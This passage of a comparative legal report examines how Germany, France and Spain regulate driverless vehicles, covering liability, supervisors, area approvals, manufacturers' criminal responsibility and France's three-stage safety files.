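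Insurers need similar evidence to recover money from a manufacturer. The Bundestag's research service reports that such claims often fail for lack of proof and that uncertainty about access to data can delay settlements. One expert proposed, in a submission to the Bundestag's hearing on the bill, that a neutral trustee hold the data and pass them on in anonymous form. A trustee would stop the keeper from controlling the evidence, but anonymous data would be of limited use in a claim about a particular crash.

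### What the German law has produced

On 27 April 2026 the KBA told the research service that no vehicle in Germany held an operating permit for level 4. It had authorised about 250 vehicles to test level 3 or level 4 functions, and about 15 projects were testing automated buses and shuttles in public transport. One project, in Friedrichshafen and Mannheim, had just ended after 58 months.

The test rules require a technical supervisor on site, so none of these tests could rely on a distant control room alone. The KBA can waive many parts of the ordinance, but not this requirement. The DGT's programme is more permissive on paper, because its third phase can allow an empty driver's seat with remote supervision.

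Companies continued to apply for test permits in 2026. The Chinese company Momenta obtained a nationwide permit for level 4 tests in city traffic, according to *Momenta erhält deutschlandweite Zulassung für Testfahrten der Stufe 4* (2026). The BumbleB shuttle received a permit for tests on public roads in November, according to idw's *Erprobungsgenehmigung für automatisiertes Shuttle auf öffentlicher Straße* (2026). Waymo plans to test in Munich and open a commercial service there towards the end of 2027, according to Kizilirmak's *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (2026).

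Section 1l of the Act requires the transport ministry to evaluate the law after the end of 2023. The research service's review of legal obstacles, completed in May 2026, draws on three outside studies and industry statements but lists no official evaluation among its sources. No vehicle is in regular operation, so an evaluation could provide little evidence of how safely the system works.

Germany's experience with level 3 also shows that legalising a system doesn't guarantee that manufacturers will keep selling it. Since 2017 German law has allowed drivers to turn their attention away from the road while an approved system drives, which Spanish law still doesn't clearly permit. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both sold such systems for around €6,000, but in early 2026 they announced that they were dropping them, citing high costs and low demand.

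### Whether the German rules are too heavy

The digital industry association Bitkom blames the division of powers between the states for part of the delay. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), it asks the states to apply a binding common guide when they approve operating areas. The transport ministry published a guide in 2024, but only as a recommendation. Bitkom wants a single body, such as the KBA, to take over all these approvals later.

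The problem was foreseeable. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, complained in comments on the bill, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, that it was unclear which authority would be responsible. Centralisation has a drawback, however, because a local authority is more likely to know that a junction floods or that a school closes its street at eight. A binding national standard, with decisions left to local authorities, would probably solve most of the problem.

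Companies also find the qualifications required of supervisors and inspection staff too high, according to a 2024 study by the research institute Fraunhofer IAO. An engineering degree does seem excessive for someone who mainly decides whether a car may carry out a manoeuvre, such as passing a van. The ordinance partly meets this objection by allowing assistants without degrees, but they must work under a qualified supervisor. The daily inspection is easier to justify for a new technology than for a fleet with years of clean records.

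The VDV, the association of public transport companies, objects to requiring a new assessment of the whole system for software updates that only improve comfort. Its objection is reasonable if someone other than the developer can confirm that the update doesn't affect safety functions.

In a presentation for the German Aerospace Center, Fischer (2025) pointed out that reliably telling people from objects still takes great technical effort, although the Act requires a car to prioritise human life over property. He proposed rules that depend on speed. A slow shuttle can brake for anything in its path, while a car on a fast road has to distinguish a person from a plastic bag.

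These complaints don't prove that the law caused the delay. The research service warns that the outside studies draw on industry opinions, so their agreement with the industry is weaker evidence than it looks. The VDV accepts that regular driverless operation is already possible in principle. Kizilirmak sees the slow start as an understandable result of a system that puts testing and proof of safety before rapid growth, though he also counts more than 8,000 commercial robotaxis in the United States and China.

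Deployment also depends on the supply of vehicles. Volkswagen will not begin series production of its driverless ID. Buzz AD in Hannover until 2027, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026). The EU's small-series limit also discourages investment in large fleets. Simpler area approvals would have helped a company that had cars ready, but would not have made more cars available.

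### France: the manufacturer's criminal responsibility

France adopted Ordinance 2021-443 in April 2021 and Decree 2021-873 in June. An ordinance lets the French Government legislate on matters normally reserved for statute, provided Parliament authorises it. Parliament had given this authorisation in the mobility law of December 2019.

The ordinance frees drivers from criminal responsibility for offences that result from the car's manoeuvres while the automated system is in control and they are using it properly. They must remain ready to take over, and they become responsible again if they don't do so in time when the system prompts them, if they ignore the police, or if they fail to give way to an emergency vehicle.

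If someone is killed or injured while the system is driving as intended, the manufacturer or its representative in the EU can be criminally responsible instead. The prosecutor still has to prove fault.

That requirement makes convictions difficult, because the manufacturer may be the only one that knows what its tests found. Dropping it would let a court convict a company that had taken every reasonable precaution, which is hard to justify in criminal law. Victims can claim compensation without a conviction. A French law of 1985 lets them claim from the driver or the vehicle's custodian, so they may still have someone to claim from when there is no driver.

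### France's three safety files

Driverless passenger services in France run as *automated road transport systems*, on routes or in zones defined in advance. The decree requires a safety demonstration in three stages:

1. The design file covers the vehicles and technical equipment, and the conditions in which they can work safely.
2. The preliminary safety file applies that design to a particular route or zone and shows how the service will deal with its risks.
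3. The safety file shows, before passengers come on board, that the completed system and its operating and maintenance rules are safe.

A State-approved independent body assesses the files. The organiser of the service, often a local transport authority, then decides whether to open it. The system must be at least as safe overall as comparable existing services. Remote operators need specific authorisation for the job.

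This model would suit a robotaxi service in one district, but a company that wanted to expand quickly would have to repeat the local stages for each new zone, although it could reuse its design file. A more serious objection is that an organiser eager for a new service makes the final decision on its safety. The independent assessment reduces this conflict of interest, provided that the assessor doesn't depend on the same few clients for its income.

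France has gone further than Germany in testing without staff on board. In February 2025 WeRide announced that it had received a French permit to test a shuttle on public roads in the Drôme with nobody inside to supervise it. Because this was a test permit, it is little evidence of how well the three-stage procedure works for permanent services.

### How Spain's draft differs

| | Germany | France | Spain's draft |
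|---|---|---|---|
| In place of the driver | The system, with a technical supervisor | The system, with an authorised remote operator in transport services | The system, which counts as the driver for parts of the Circulation Regulation |
| Who approves the area | An authority under state law, or a federal company on federal motorways | The service organiser, after an independent assessment | No separate approval: the system holder defines it and the traffic authority enters it on the permit |
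| Who pays victims without fault | The keeper | The driver or custodian | Unchanged: the driver |
| Legal basis | Act of parliament, then an ordinance | Ordinance authorised by Parliament, then a decree | Royal decree under powers granted in 2021 |

German law sets technical requirements for the car and divides the remaining duties among the keeper, the manufacturer and the supervisor, without calling the software a driver. Spain's draft has a single system holder who guarantees compliance, so a victim or an authority can more easily tell whom to contact. But the German rules set out each participant's everyday tasks, while the Spanish draft doesn't even set qualifications for remote operators.

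Madrid's city council would have more influence under either the German or the French model. Under the German model, the state authority would have to consult it about the streets in the area, and under the French model, a local transport authority could itself be the organiser. Spain's central State regulates traffic, so Spain couldn't simply copy the German division of powers, but it could require the traffic authority to consult the council before issuing a permit.

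France belongs to both the Geneva and Vienna Conventions, so it is still bound by the Geneva rule on drivers in its relations with some states. It has authorised driverless services anyway. This gives Spain an example from a neighbouring country in a similar legal position, though it doesn't prove that such services are compatible with the Geneva rule.

The countries differ most clearly in what they put in a statute. Germany used an Act to create the technical supervisor, assign the keeper's duties, double the liability limits and extend compulsory insurance, and left technical detail to the ordinance. France dealt with criminal responsibility in an ordinance that Parliament had authorised. Spain's Government would decide by royal decree who counts as the driver, and its draft leaves penalties and compensation largely as they are.

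Spain would find the French rule on manufacturers especially hard to copy by decree. Companies can be guilty of negligent homicide or injury in France but not in Spain. Changing this in Spain would take an organic law, which needs an absolute majority in the Congreso de los Diputados.
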